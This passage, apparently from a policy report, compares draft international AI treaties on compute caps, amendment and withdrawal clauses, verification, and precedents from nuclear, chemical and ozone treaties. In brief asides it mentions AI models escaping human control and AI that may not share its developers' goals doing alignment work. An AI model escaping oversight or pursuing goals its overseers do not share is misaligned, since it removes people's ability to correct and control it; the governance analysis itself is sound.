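The plan would probably reduce competition among the founders, and perhaps among American companies if the government hired several of them for one project. Its effect on China is more doubtful. Forethought acknowledges that its project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. If AGI would totally disempower the countries left out, as the essay warns could happen to America's allies, Beijing has reason to fear the same outcome, and a 0.88% share of the profits would do little to reassure it.

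The essay also suggests that chip suppliers might promise to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project. That would widen the project's lead, but it would contradict the treaty text, which lets member countries buy frontier chips themselves. It would also give China a reason to develop its chip industry faster, before the gap became permanent.

MAGIC is better designed on this point, because Hausenloy and colleagues want both the United States and China to champion it from the start. A joint project is more likely to reduce racing if the main rivals take part, but governments that spy on each other would then have to share the most dangerous research.

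A project by the bridge powers alone would add another competitor to the race unless it came with a moratorium. But Forethought lists the threat to build an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways American allies could push the United States to share control. The threat would be most credible if the allies had already started building, which would mean they had already joined the race.

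## Framework conventions and their protocols

The MIRI agreement, the compute-cap treaty and the Forethought draft each put their main obligations in a single text, so governments must accept or reject them together. Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general duties and set up a standing conference, then negotiate protocols with specific rules. A government can ratify the convention without ratifying any protocol, which makes the first step easy, but the more demanding obligations may come late or never.

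### CIGI's three objectives

The convention that CIGI proposed in 2024 would have three objectives, and the paper sketches nine possible protocols to serve them.

| Objective | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; fair distribution of the income from AI |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation by extremely persuasive AI; military uses |
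| Make legitimate decisions | Decisions about future AI that affect everyone; worldwide debate about AGI and sentient AI |

CIGI argues that markets alone will not bring the benefits of AI to everyone who could use it, since only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. It wants countries to promise to share the income from AI before anyone has earned it, when the promise is easier to make. This is sensible for countries that do not know whether they will gain or lose from AI, but less persuasive for the United States, which already controls most of the world's AI computing power and can guess that it would be paying.

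CIGI included the third objective because a few people in a handful of companies now make choices that affect everyone. It wants a representative process to decide, for example, whether and when to build systems far beyond human abilities, and what rights AI systems should have if they gain moral standing. CIGI does not say what the two protocols on these questions would contain.

### The safety protocol

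CIGI would start with the protocol on public safety, because the harm could be catastrophic and come within a few years, and every country wants to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
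| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve |

The tiers depend on risk, and training compute is only one indicator of a system's tier. Officials could therefore reclassify models as technology changed without rewriting the rules. CIGI describes two extremes. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few models would need the joint laboratory and none would be forbidden. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

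Somebody has to estimate the risk, and CIGI admits that the methods for doing so are at an early stage. Where scientists disagree, it would have regulators act on the most cautious reasonable estimate. For example, governments might set the limit for tier four at a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, a figure CIGI mentions as a typical limit for severe core damage at a nuclear plant. If estimates for a new model ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, regulators would have to forbid it because the highest estimate would be a hundred times the limit, even though the lowest would be a hundredth of it. With disagreement that wide, the rule for handling uncertainty would affect the decision more than the limit itself.

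Five institutions would run the system:

- a council to set the tiers and decide on enforcement
- a scientific commission to assess risks
- an agency to write licensing standards and monitor compliance
- the joint laboratory
- an adjudicator to settle disputes

This arrangement avoids one weakness of MAGIC, whose consortium would judge the safety of its own models. CIGI's laboratory could build a system above the licensing limit only if the council authorised it on the agency's recommendation. But CIGI does not specify who would sit on the council or how it would vote, so readers cannot tell how independent that check would be.

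### A few clauses and a lot of description

The 34-page CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues mostly describes the convention instead of drafting it. Only three sample obligations and two of the protocol's principles use the binding "shall". The first obligation would forbid states from letting anyone within their "sphere of effective control" build or run AI that poses an unacceptable danger to the public worldwide. The other two would require states to enforce common standards and cooperate with verification.

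A negotiator could start from these sentences but would need to revise them. The first exempts systems that "the international community" has authorised, but no such body exists to authorise them. The paper has no wording on entry into force or withdrawal, and it gives eight of the nine protocols little more than a line in a diagram. CIGI lists developing a model convention among its next steps, so its proposal is best read as a treaty outline with a few model provisions.

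CIGI proposes that governments adopt the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible and improve them later. The convention itself would create little more than a conference of the parties. The protocols would provide for other institutions, possibly by adapting existing bodies. A core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first, although CIGI wants it to apply to everyone eventually.

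Starting with a core group is the most practical of these ideas, but it conflicts with CIGI's principle that a globally representative process should make all decisions about global risks. A core group without the United States or China would also leave a gap in the first obligation, because its members would be promising not to build systems that they mostly could not build anyway.

### When a framework convention suits AI

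In *Beyond a piecemeal approach*, Villalobos and Maas compare framework conventions with the usual alternative, separate treaties that each settle one issue in detail. They consider the framework the better choice in two situations.

A framework convention could help with political deadlock. For example, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with limits loose enough to protect their lead, while China and a group of developing countries conclude another that emphasises sharing benefits. A framework convention could contain general promises on both subjects and keep all these countries in one system. It would also assure each country of a seat in later negotiations, since the parties could not simply choose new partners for each issue.

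The other reason to leave detailed rules to protocols is uncertainty. In what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, regulators at first know too little about a technology's effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Detailed treaties are also hard to amend, so a rushed one might lock in poor rules for decades. Protocols let governments wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, the convention sets minimum standards, and countries can pass stricter laws.

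The first argument is weaker than the second, because the deadlock may return at the next stage. With CIGI's nine protocols, the United States could join the one on public safety and skip the one on distributing income, while a poorer country did the reverse. The two blocs would then have separate rules inside the same convention. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge this danger, and their suggestion to limit certain benefits of AI to countries that meet the treaty's obligations would reduce it.

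### When it delays hard obligations

Vague duties are a problem when the danger is urgent. Some governments will treat the minimum as enough, and a convention can create the illusion that states have dealt with the subject. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate. The same disagreements will then slow the protocols.

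The dates they collected show how long this can take.

| Protocol or later agreement | Parent convention | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone convention | 4 months |
| Cartagena Protocol | Convention on Biological Diversity | 10 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | Climate convention | 11 years |
| Nagoya Protocol | Convention on Biological Diversity | 21 years |
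| Paris Agreement | Climate convention | 22 years |

If an AI convention took effect in 2028 and its safety protocol followed as slowly as the Cartagena Protocol did, the binding limits would take effect in 2038. CIGI's plan therefore depends on the protocol following as quickly as it did for ozone, which is the exception in this table.

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention with detailed obligations where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating transport in detail and leaving liability for a later protocol. From the start, an AI convention could ban certain systems and have an existing or new institution check compliance. It could also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to other members' markets depend on meeting safety standards.

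Much depends on whether states agree on anything specific. As evidence that they do, Villalobos and Maas point to General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to a growing view that some uses should be off limits. But a government can vote for safe AI in a non-binding resolution without agreeing on which systems are unsafe. One of the bans Villalobos and Maas suggest would cover highly advanced AI capable of longer-range planning, which could directly conflict with the interests of companies that sell AI agents.

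Deadlines for protocols would help only a little, because a government could attend every session and reject every text, as it could under the compute-cap treaty's duty to discuss sharing benefits. Market access is a more promising tool, because it gives a reluctant government something to lose. Villalobos and Maas cite research that found treaties were more effective when they linked legal duties to economic incentives.

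### Annexes for each sector

Scholars proposed the Munich draft convention on AI, data and human rights before 2023. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025), published in a Pakistani law journal, also proposes a treaty focused on human rights. The treaty would be binding and would have tiered obligations, annexes for particular sectors and a new body called the Global AI Observatory.

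Their main concerns are biased algorithms, surveillance and companies that move to countries with weak rules. They cite facial recognition, which makes more errors with people of colour and has led to wrongful arrests. They worry most about poorer countries, where people may lack strong courts to protect them and governments have had little say in the rules.

Governments can join the easy protocols and skip the rest. Annexes could prevent this, because a government that ratifies a treaty normally accepts its annexes as well. The treaty would take longer to negotiate, however, unless the parties agree on a way to add annexes later.

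Sectors are also an awkward way to divide general-purpose AI. The same model might advise a hospital, a police force and a bank, and so come under three annexes. A model that escaped human control might fit none of them. CIGI's tiers would suit that case better, because they classify a system by how dangerous it is rather than by who uses it. A sectoral annex would be more useful for a biased policing tool, which poses no threat to global public safety.

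### How states rewrote one clause

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, began negotiating its AI convention in spring 2022, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). The negotiations lasted about two years and included member governments, observer states from outside Europe, the EU, companies and civil society groups.

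The clause on private companies changed substantially. The committee's chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that June. Article 4 applied the convention to the design, development and use of AI by "public or private actors". Public bodies had some extra duties, but companies had to meet the same basic standards.

Article 3 of the adopted text applies the convention fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, a government must address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

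If a private bank used AI to refuse a customer a mortgage and this affected the customer's rights, Article 7 of the zero draft would have entitled the customer to have a person review the decision, on terms set by national law. Under the adopted text, the customer's protection depends more heavily on how the government chose to address companies' use of AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such choices. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

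This compromise lets governments with opposite views on regulating business join the same treaty. It also makes the rules most flexible for private companies, which build nearly all of the leading AI models.

The exemptions also grew. The zero draft excluded national defence from its scope but mentioned national security only as a reason to restrict certain individual rights. Villalobos and Maas point out that the adopted convention has exceptions for both, and for activities before a system is deployed. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own data centre could therefore fall largely outside the treaty. Villalobos and Maas add that most of the remaining obligations repeat existing international rules. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement.

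The convention is about human rights, so its omission of compute caps is weak evidence of whether states would accept them. It is better evidence of how states treat companies and security agencies when a treaty would apply to them. CIGI's first sample obligation covers every dangerous system under a state's control, whether a company or an army runs it, and negotiators would probably try to weaken it for companies and security agencies too.

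### Signed by many, ratified by two

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, when Albania signed. They are the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China.

Other countries can join, but Villalobos and Maas note that the existing parties must agree unanimously. They expect some countries to stay away because those countries had little part in the negotiations. India has never signed the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, partly for that reason. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for monitoring, according to a Council of Europe note on joining.

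Signing has proved much easier than ratifying. The European Parliament backed EU signature by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified two months later, on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe had listed no further ratification by early November.

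According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state. Three more ratifications would be enough, provided that at least two came from members. The convention would enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the last required ratification. If that ratification came on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, nearly five years after the zero draft.

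## Amending the treaty, joining it and leaving it

The only AI treaty that states have concluded will have taken nearly five years from first draft to entry into force, even if the remaining ratifications arrive this month. States would need to revise a cap on training compute faster than that. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run at a fixed cap would after five years be equivalent to one that used 243 times as much compute at the start. The drafts with numerical limits therefore include provisions meant to make those limits easier to change than the rest of the treaty.

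### Changing a threshold

Under Article XIII of the MIRI agreement, the coalition's technical body can test any model that a developer trains within the legal limits. Governments may receive a summary of the results, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The tests help officials decide whether to change the training limits, the size of cluster owners must declare, or the boundaries of banned research.

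Suppose the body tests a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and finds on 1 March that the model can do much of an AI researcher's work. The Director-General can lower the cap to 10²³ FLOP the same day, because Article III allows an immediate change where delay would pose a security risk. If China withholds consent on the Executive Council, the change lapses after thirty days and the cap returns to 10²⁴ FLOP on 31 March.

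China's refusal would matter less for training runs, because American inspectors could still turn down each new run above 10²³ FLOP. The United States would have no equivalent safeguard for chips. If the Director-General cut the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, an owner with twelve would have to move them to a monitored facility. Article V gives governments 120 days to move clusters when the agreement begins, but it sets no timetable for later changes. An owner who expected the council to disagree could wait a month.

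Less urgent changes are easier to make. Article XIV lets the technical body revise definitions and methods unless a council member vetoes the revision. If the council does nothing, an ordinary change therefore stays in force, while an emergency one expires. Keeping an emergency limit in place until both countries agreed to remove it would be safer, but it would make the Director-General much more powerful.

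Scher and colleagues want officials to notice if somebody discovers a way of prompting an old model that makes it far more capable. But the testing in Article XIII covers only models from declared training under the agreement, so it would miss an older model that nobody had trained further. The older models include the most powerful ones, such as Grok 4.

The original compute-cap treaty, which Miotti revised in September 2025, had yearly reviews and also let any country apply stricter rules at home, including rules based on measures other than computation, such as test scores. In the Forethought draft, the joint project can change its own threshold, and the United States could probably make that change alone because it is not a major decision.

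### Rewriting the articles

Amendments change the main text of a treaty. In the MIRI agreement, only the Executive Council can formally propose one. It must send the proposal to every party with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them.

Suppose Indonesia joins partly because only council members pay for the regular budget. The United States and China could later amend Article III to charge every party, and Indonesia would have to pay without having had a vote. They could also lengthen the notice period for withdrawal from one year to five. The draft requires no delay between the council's decision and its effect, so Indonesia might not have time to give notice under the old rule.

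By joining, Indonesia would have consented in advance to whatever the council decided. The Vienna Convention's default rules would protect Indonesia, because they let every party help negotiate an amendment and bind only the parties that accept it. But the convention lets a treaty set different rules, and Article XIV does.

Some existing treaties allow changes that bind even the states that disagree. An amendment to the UN Charter binds all members once two-thirds of them ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Parties to the ozone treaty can tighten some limits by a vote that binds everyone. Article XIV goes much further, since two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others. This is probably lawful, but a parliament that approved one text might find its country bound by a very different one.

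Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. That works unless both governments feel the pressure at once. The commentary also says that revisions "require substantial support from the parties". This was accurate in the online draft, which contains the same sentence, but it no longer describes the rule.

The online draft of If Anyone Builds It does almost the reverse. Under Article XIV, any party can propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it and all of them must then accept it. If the council recommends the change, 90 days of silence counts as acceptance, but a single rejection still defeats it. This would protect Indonesia from unwelcome amendments, but it would also let a country as small as Monaco stop everyone else from correcting a mistake. MIRI says that it followed the rigid process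 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its rule is much more rigid, because that treaty requires the votes of only a majority of the parties.

The original compute-cap treaty has no amendment clause, so the Vienna Convention's default rules would apply. If 50 of 80 parties amended the treaty to lower the cap, the other 30 could keep the old cap, and companies could move their training to those countries. The Forethought draft avoids this by making amendments binding on all parties once they receive two-thirds of the weighted votes.

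Both MIRI texts also provide for a review conference every three years. Under the MIRI agreement, all parties may attend and assess how well the agreement is working, but the council does not have to act on their assessment. MIRI accepts that the interval may need to be shorter because AI changes quickly. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States have never amended that treaty, but they have adapted it through agreements at review conferences held every five years. That method depends on consensus, which the 2026 conference failed to reach.

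### How a country joins

The MIRI agreement refers repeatedly to its entry into force but never specifies when or how that happens. The 120 days for registering chips and the three years before the first review conference both start on that date. The date also determines which models count as old and therefore face the stricter limit on further training.

None of the fifteen articles covers ratification or accession either. The text leaves open whether a president's signature would be enough to bind a country. This matters especially in the United States, where the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but presidents conclude many international agreements without that vote.

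The Vienna Convention fills such gaps, but its default rules don't suit this agreement. A treaty without an entry clause takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. This is manageable if only the United States and China negotiate, but if forty countries do, any one of them could hold up the rest. A country that wants to join later needs a clause allowing it, clear evidence that the negotiators meant to allow it, or the consent of all existing parties. MIRI expects other nations to join after the first two, so without an accession clause, one party might try to keep out a rival whose chips the coalition badly needs to monitor.

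Negotiators could fix this in a few sentences. For example, the agreement could take effect when both the United States and China have ratified it, and bind each later member a month after that country deposits its ratification.

The compute-cap treaty already has most of these provisions, although any two countries could bring it into force. Other countries can accede afterwards, and the treaty binds each of them 30 days later.

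Under the Forethought draft, countries and large companies join by buying equity and accepting the rules. A two-thirds vote can exclude an applicant that is willing to do both. The draft does not specify when the treaty takes effect. The conditional treaty, MAGIC and the open letter linked to TAISC leave the rules for joining to negotiators. Diplomats usually treat these clauses as standard. For example, a March 2024 draft of the Council of Europe convention lists separate articles on amendments, dispute settlement, entry into force and accession.

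### What it costs to leave

Under Article XV, the MIRI agreement has unlimited duration. A party may leave if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a standard phrase in arms control treaties. It must give the technical body twelve months' notice.

During those twelve months, the country must help officials certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place all its covered chip clusters under council-approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. It must do the same with other assets that could help someone build superintelligence, including equipment for making advanced chips.

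South Korea could leave only by giving up one of its largest industries, because the agreement's definition of advanced chips covers much of what Samsung's factories produce. Malawi, which has no covered clusters or chip factories, would lose little beyond permission to buy AI chips. The exit terms are therefore harshest for the countries whose membership matters most. Those countries may hesitate to join, although staying out would also harm them.

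Older treaties ask much less of a departing member.

| Treaty or draft | Notice | Reasons | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Must state the extraordinary events | No surrender required |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Must state the extraordinary events | No surrender required |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | Must state the extraordinary events | No surrender required |
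| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | None needed | No surrender required |
| Compute-cap treaty | 6 months | Must state the extraordinary events | No surrender required |
| Both MIRI texts | 12 months | Extraordinary events, but no duty to state them | Surrender or disable |
| Forethought draft | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found no real precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment. They added the requirement because a country that kept its chips could quickly exceed the cap on training runs. With 10,000 H100s, it could complete a run a hundred times the cap in about four months. Article XV sets no deadlines within the twelve months, however, so a government could keep its largest clusters running until the final week. A schedule that required it to give up the largest clusters first would be safer.

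Oddly, neither MIRI text requires a country to give a written reason for leaving. A public explanation would let other governments respond and perhaps change the country's mind. The withdrawal notice goes only to the technical body, which must share it with the United States and China but has no explicit duty to tell anyone else.

North Korea shows how a government can exploit a notice period. In 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions that followed did not stop the programme. Article XV does not specify whether a country can pause its notice and resume it years later, so negotiators should require a new twelve-month notice period after any pause.

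The exit terms would be hardest to enforce against the two most powerful members. If the United States gave notice, it would stay on the council for another year and could veto every proposed destination for its chips. It would still have to disable the chips, but it could also veto a finding that it had not. Once it left, China would be the council's only member. Read literally, Article XIV would then let China amend the agreement alone. Article IV would still require American inspectors to approve every monitored training run.

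In practice, the agreement would probably collapse before then. The INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, also had unlimited duration. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

A country that completes its withdrawal from the MIRI agreement could still face Protective Actions, including military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence. The legal objections to such actions are the same as for a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions, not a single government.

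They also suggest stronger barriers that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. All new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries able to seize them. These measures would work better than Article XV against a government that refused to cooperate. But they would also let a rival cripple a country's AI services during an unrelated crisis, which may be why the draft relies on milder terms.

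The Forethought draft has the opposite problem, because it has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to such a treaty cannot leave without the others' consent unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. To leave without that consent, the Netherlands would have to argue that one of those exceptions applied. The draft does not specify what would happen to the country's equity or to any of the project's data centres on Dutch soil.

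### How would the halt end?

The preamble of the MIRI agreement opposes the creation of superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that the ban is temporary. Article I contains no such limit, and no article sets out what would have to change for the ban to end.

In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest that before lifting the ban, world leaders might want reliable alignment methods, controls on misuse, and solutions to mass unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. None of these conditions would bind the council. The United States and China could agree to lift the ban before any of them were met, and either country could keep it in place after all of them were. The paper's staged plan ends with the safe creation of superintelligence, a stage it describes in one sentence.

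Some people who favour a controlled slowdown, in which developers keep building more capable AI under supervision, object that this is not an exit plan. They think alignment researchers need more than time. Researchers also need computing power and capable models, to study and to use as assistants, and a halt would restrict both. They also doubt that the agreement could last for decades, and report that similar arrangements often broke down in their war games. If the agreement collapsed after fifteen years, the race might resume with more competitors and not much more knowledge of how to control AI.

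Defenders of the halt reply that the agreement does provide a way to end it, because it sets up a council that can change the rules. Once researchers can make a credible case that a system would be safe, the council can let development resume. By then, people will know far more than today's drafters about what makes such a case credible. Until then, researchers who need a large experiment could ask permission to run one, and Article IV already allows exemptions from the cap for safety evaluations.

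Scher and colleagues are also sceptical about using AI to solve alignment. The first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the hardest problems quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Either way, people would need good reason to trust the work of a system that might not share their goals. The researchers call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble", though they accept that it might succeed if developers were much more careful than they are now.

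Nobody can yet write the test that a superintelligence should pass, as the defenders say, but a treaty could still settle who would judge the evidence, whether they must publish it, and how many countries would have to agree. The compute-cap treaty goes slightly further here than the MIRI agreement, because its agency would need "compelling evidence" of safety to lift the cap.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to hold a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI agreement could schedule a similar decision, perhaps after ten years, with the halt continuing unless the parties voted to change it. That would force governments to consider the evidence without letting a deadlock end the halt.

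The Forethought draft sets a deadline for agreeing on permanent terms, five years after AGI or 2045, but does not specify what happens if members cannot agree. An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived and the five years begin. Choosing that committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably pick the committee's members alone and delay the negotiations that might reduce its share of the votes.

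The MIRI agreement might also end even if no one has decided that AI is safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that chose to build it would have little reason to spend a year surrendering its chips first.

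## Clauses taken from nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

Many phrases in the AI drafts come from older treaties, including the "supreme interests" wording on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues follow almost every article of the MIRI agreement with a note on its precedents. They warn that a precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". A borrowed clause can also fail because the drafter left out the conditions that made the original work.

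### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides countries into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament.

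Both the compute-cap treaty and the MIRI agreement reuse its language.

| Subject | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" | Compute-cap treaty: "catastrophic consequences that would be visited upon all humankind" |
| Inspection | "verification of the fulfilment of its obligations assumed under this Treaty" | Compute-cap treaty: the same phrase, with American spelling |
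| Helping others | "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" | MIRI agreement: "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research" |
| Benefits | "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" | Compute-cap treaty: "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems" |
| Arms race | "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | Compute-cap treaty: "effective measures relating to the cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" |

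The inspection phrase is much weaker in the compute-cap treaty than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA already existed when states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to start negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days of its entry into force, and to bring the agreement into effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The compute-cap treaty applies the phrase to an agency that its parties have yet to create, and sets no deadline for creating it.

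Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to give their weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. It does not require them to stop a country that builds a bomb unaided. Scher and colleagues consider this too weak for superintelligence, so Article I of their MIRI agreement also obliges parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against projects in other countries. The agreement lets everyone keep using powerful models that already exist, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets only five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

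The commentary on the transfer rules is also wrong about Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it cites as a precedent for denying AI chips to non-parties. Article III allows a party to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons, even one outside the treaty, if the material is under IAEA safeguards. The commentary omits this safeguards requirement, which is the article's main condition, and describes the rule as a duty of nuclear-weapon states, although it binds every party.

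A closer copy of the nuclear rule would let India buy AI chips without joining the treaty, provided it kept them in monitored data centres. The MIRI agreement instead sets a presumption against such sales. The nuclear rule would probably bring more chips under inspection, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to join.

The peaceful-use bargain changed more. Article IV of the nuclear treaty gives all parties an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and a right to take part in exchanges of equipment and knowledge. The preamble to MIRI's earlier online draft for *If Anyone Builds It* refers only to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, and the November text kept that phrase. Under the MIRI agreement, countries have permission to run AI chips rather than a right to do so.

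Permission is a weaker incentive than a right, but there is good reason to prefer it here, because states could defend any large training run by citing an inalienable right to train AI. Iran has long cited Article IV in this way to defend enriching uranium, which brings a country closer to a bomb.

The wording of the compute-cap treaty's clause on sharing benefits is closer to Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to Article IV. Article V covers the use of nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals, and is more demanding than the AI clause. Other countries would pay a charge "as low as possible" for the explosive devices, with nothing added for research and development. Under a similar rule for AI, Kenya would pay for the electricity and chips needed to answer its questions, but not for developing the model. Article V was never put into practice because governments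 lost interest in engineering with nuclear explosions, whereas demand for AI is high.

The pledge to negotiate an end to an AI arms race omits the words "at an early date" and any mention of disarmament, both of which appear in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is not an encouraging model, since all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons 56 years after it took effect. The pledge is also less needed in the AI version, because the compute-cap treaty puts every party under the same cap from the start. It might apply to competition below the cap, such as hoarding chips, but a promise to negotiate would not prevent that. The MIRI agreement has no such pledge.

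### Satellites and numerical caps

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Each side monitored the other's compliance using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Scher and colleagues borrow this language for Article X, which also forbids "deliberate concealment measures".

Their definition of national technical means includes cyber capabilities, which makes the promise not to interfere much broader. If Chinese intelligence were monitoring an American data centre through a software flaw and the company fixed it, China could accuse the United States of interfering with verification. The clause protects only monitoring "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", but governments disagree about when cyber espionage meets that standard. Negotiators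 could avoid the problem by protecting only satellites and other sensors outside the monitored country's territory.

The ban on concealment would also achieve less in an AI treaty. Inspectors can count missile launchers and large radars in satellite images, but the images show only the outside of a data centre. An operator that encrypts its customers' data hides what the chips are doing, even if it doesn't intend to break the agreement.

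For the training cap, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over vague wording, but countries can still disagree over measurements. The 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so scientists in other countries can estimate its size. A training run produces no such signal, so inspectors would need access to the chips or their records.

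The commentary also gives examples of caps set below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. These are good precedents for capping training below the level companies have already reached. They are less relevant to existing models, because destroying a model is harder to verify than scrapping a warship.

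The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, a more modest precedent, allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The MIRI agreement makes a similar concession by leaving clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans a whole class of weapons but lets the chemical industry keep working. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The AI drafts instead ban training runs above a certain size, mostly regardless of purpose. This change makes sense for general-purpose AI, because a developer could use a model for medicine and later use the same model for banned research.

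The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals, including the precursors used to make weapons, into three lists called schedules. It places strict prohibitions on Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses, and requires reporting and inspection for those in Schedules 2 and 3. The Schedule 1 rule is in Article VI, but the commentary on the MIRI agreement places it in Article VII and quotes it as if it applied to listed precursors in general.

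This correction weakens the precedent for chip controls. AI chips have many peaceful uses, so they resemble the chemicals in the lower schedules more than those in Schedule 1. CIGI's four tiers are closer to the convention's graduated approach, although they classify finished AI systems rather than the inputs used to build them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has 30 days after joining to declare the "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory" of its chemical weapons. The MIRI agreement allows 120 days for a similar register of chips. Under the compute-cap treaty, parties would report "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the text sets no deadline or minimum size.

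The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare any transfers of chemical weapons or production equipment since 1946, but neither AI draft includes a similar requirement. Under the MIRI agreement, for example, a German register would list the covered clusters in Germany but not the chips that a German dealer had shipped abroad a year earlier. A record of past large sales would help inspectors trace missing chips.

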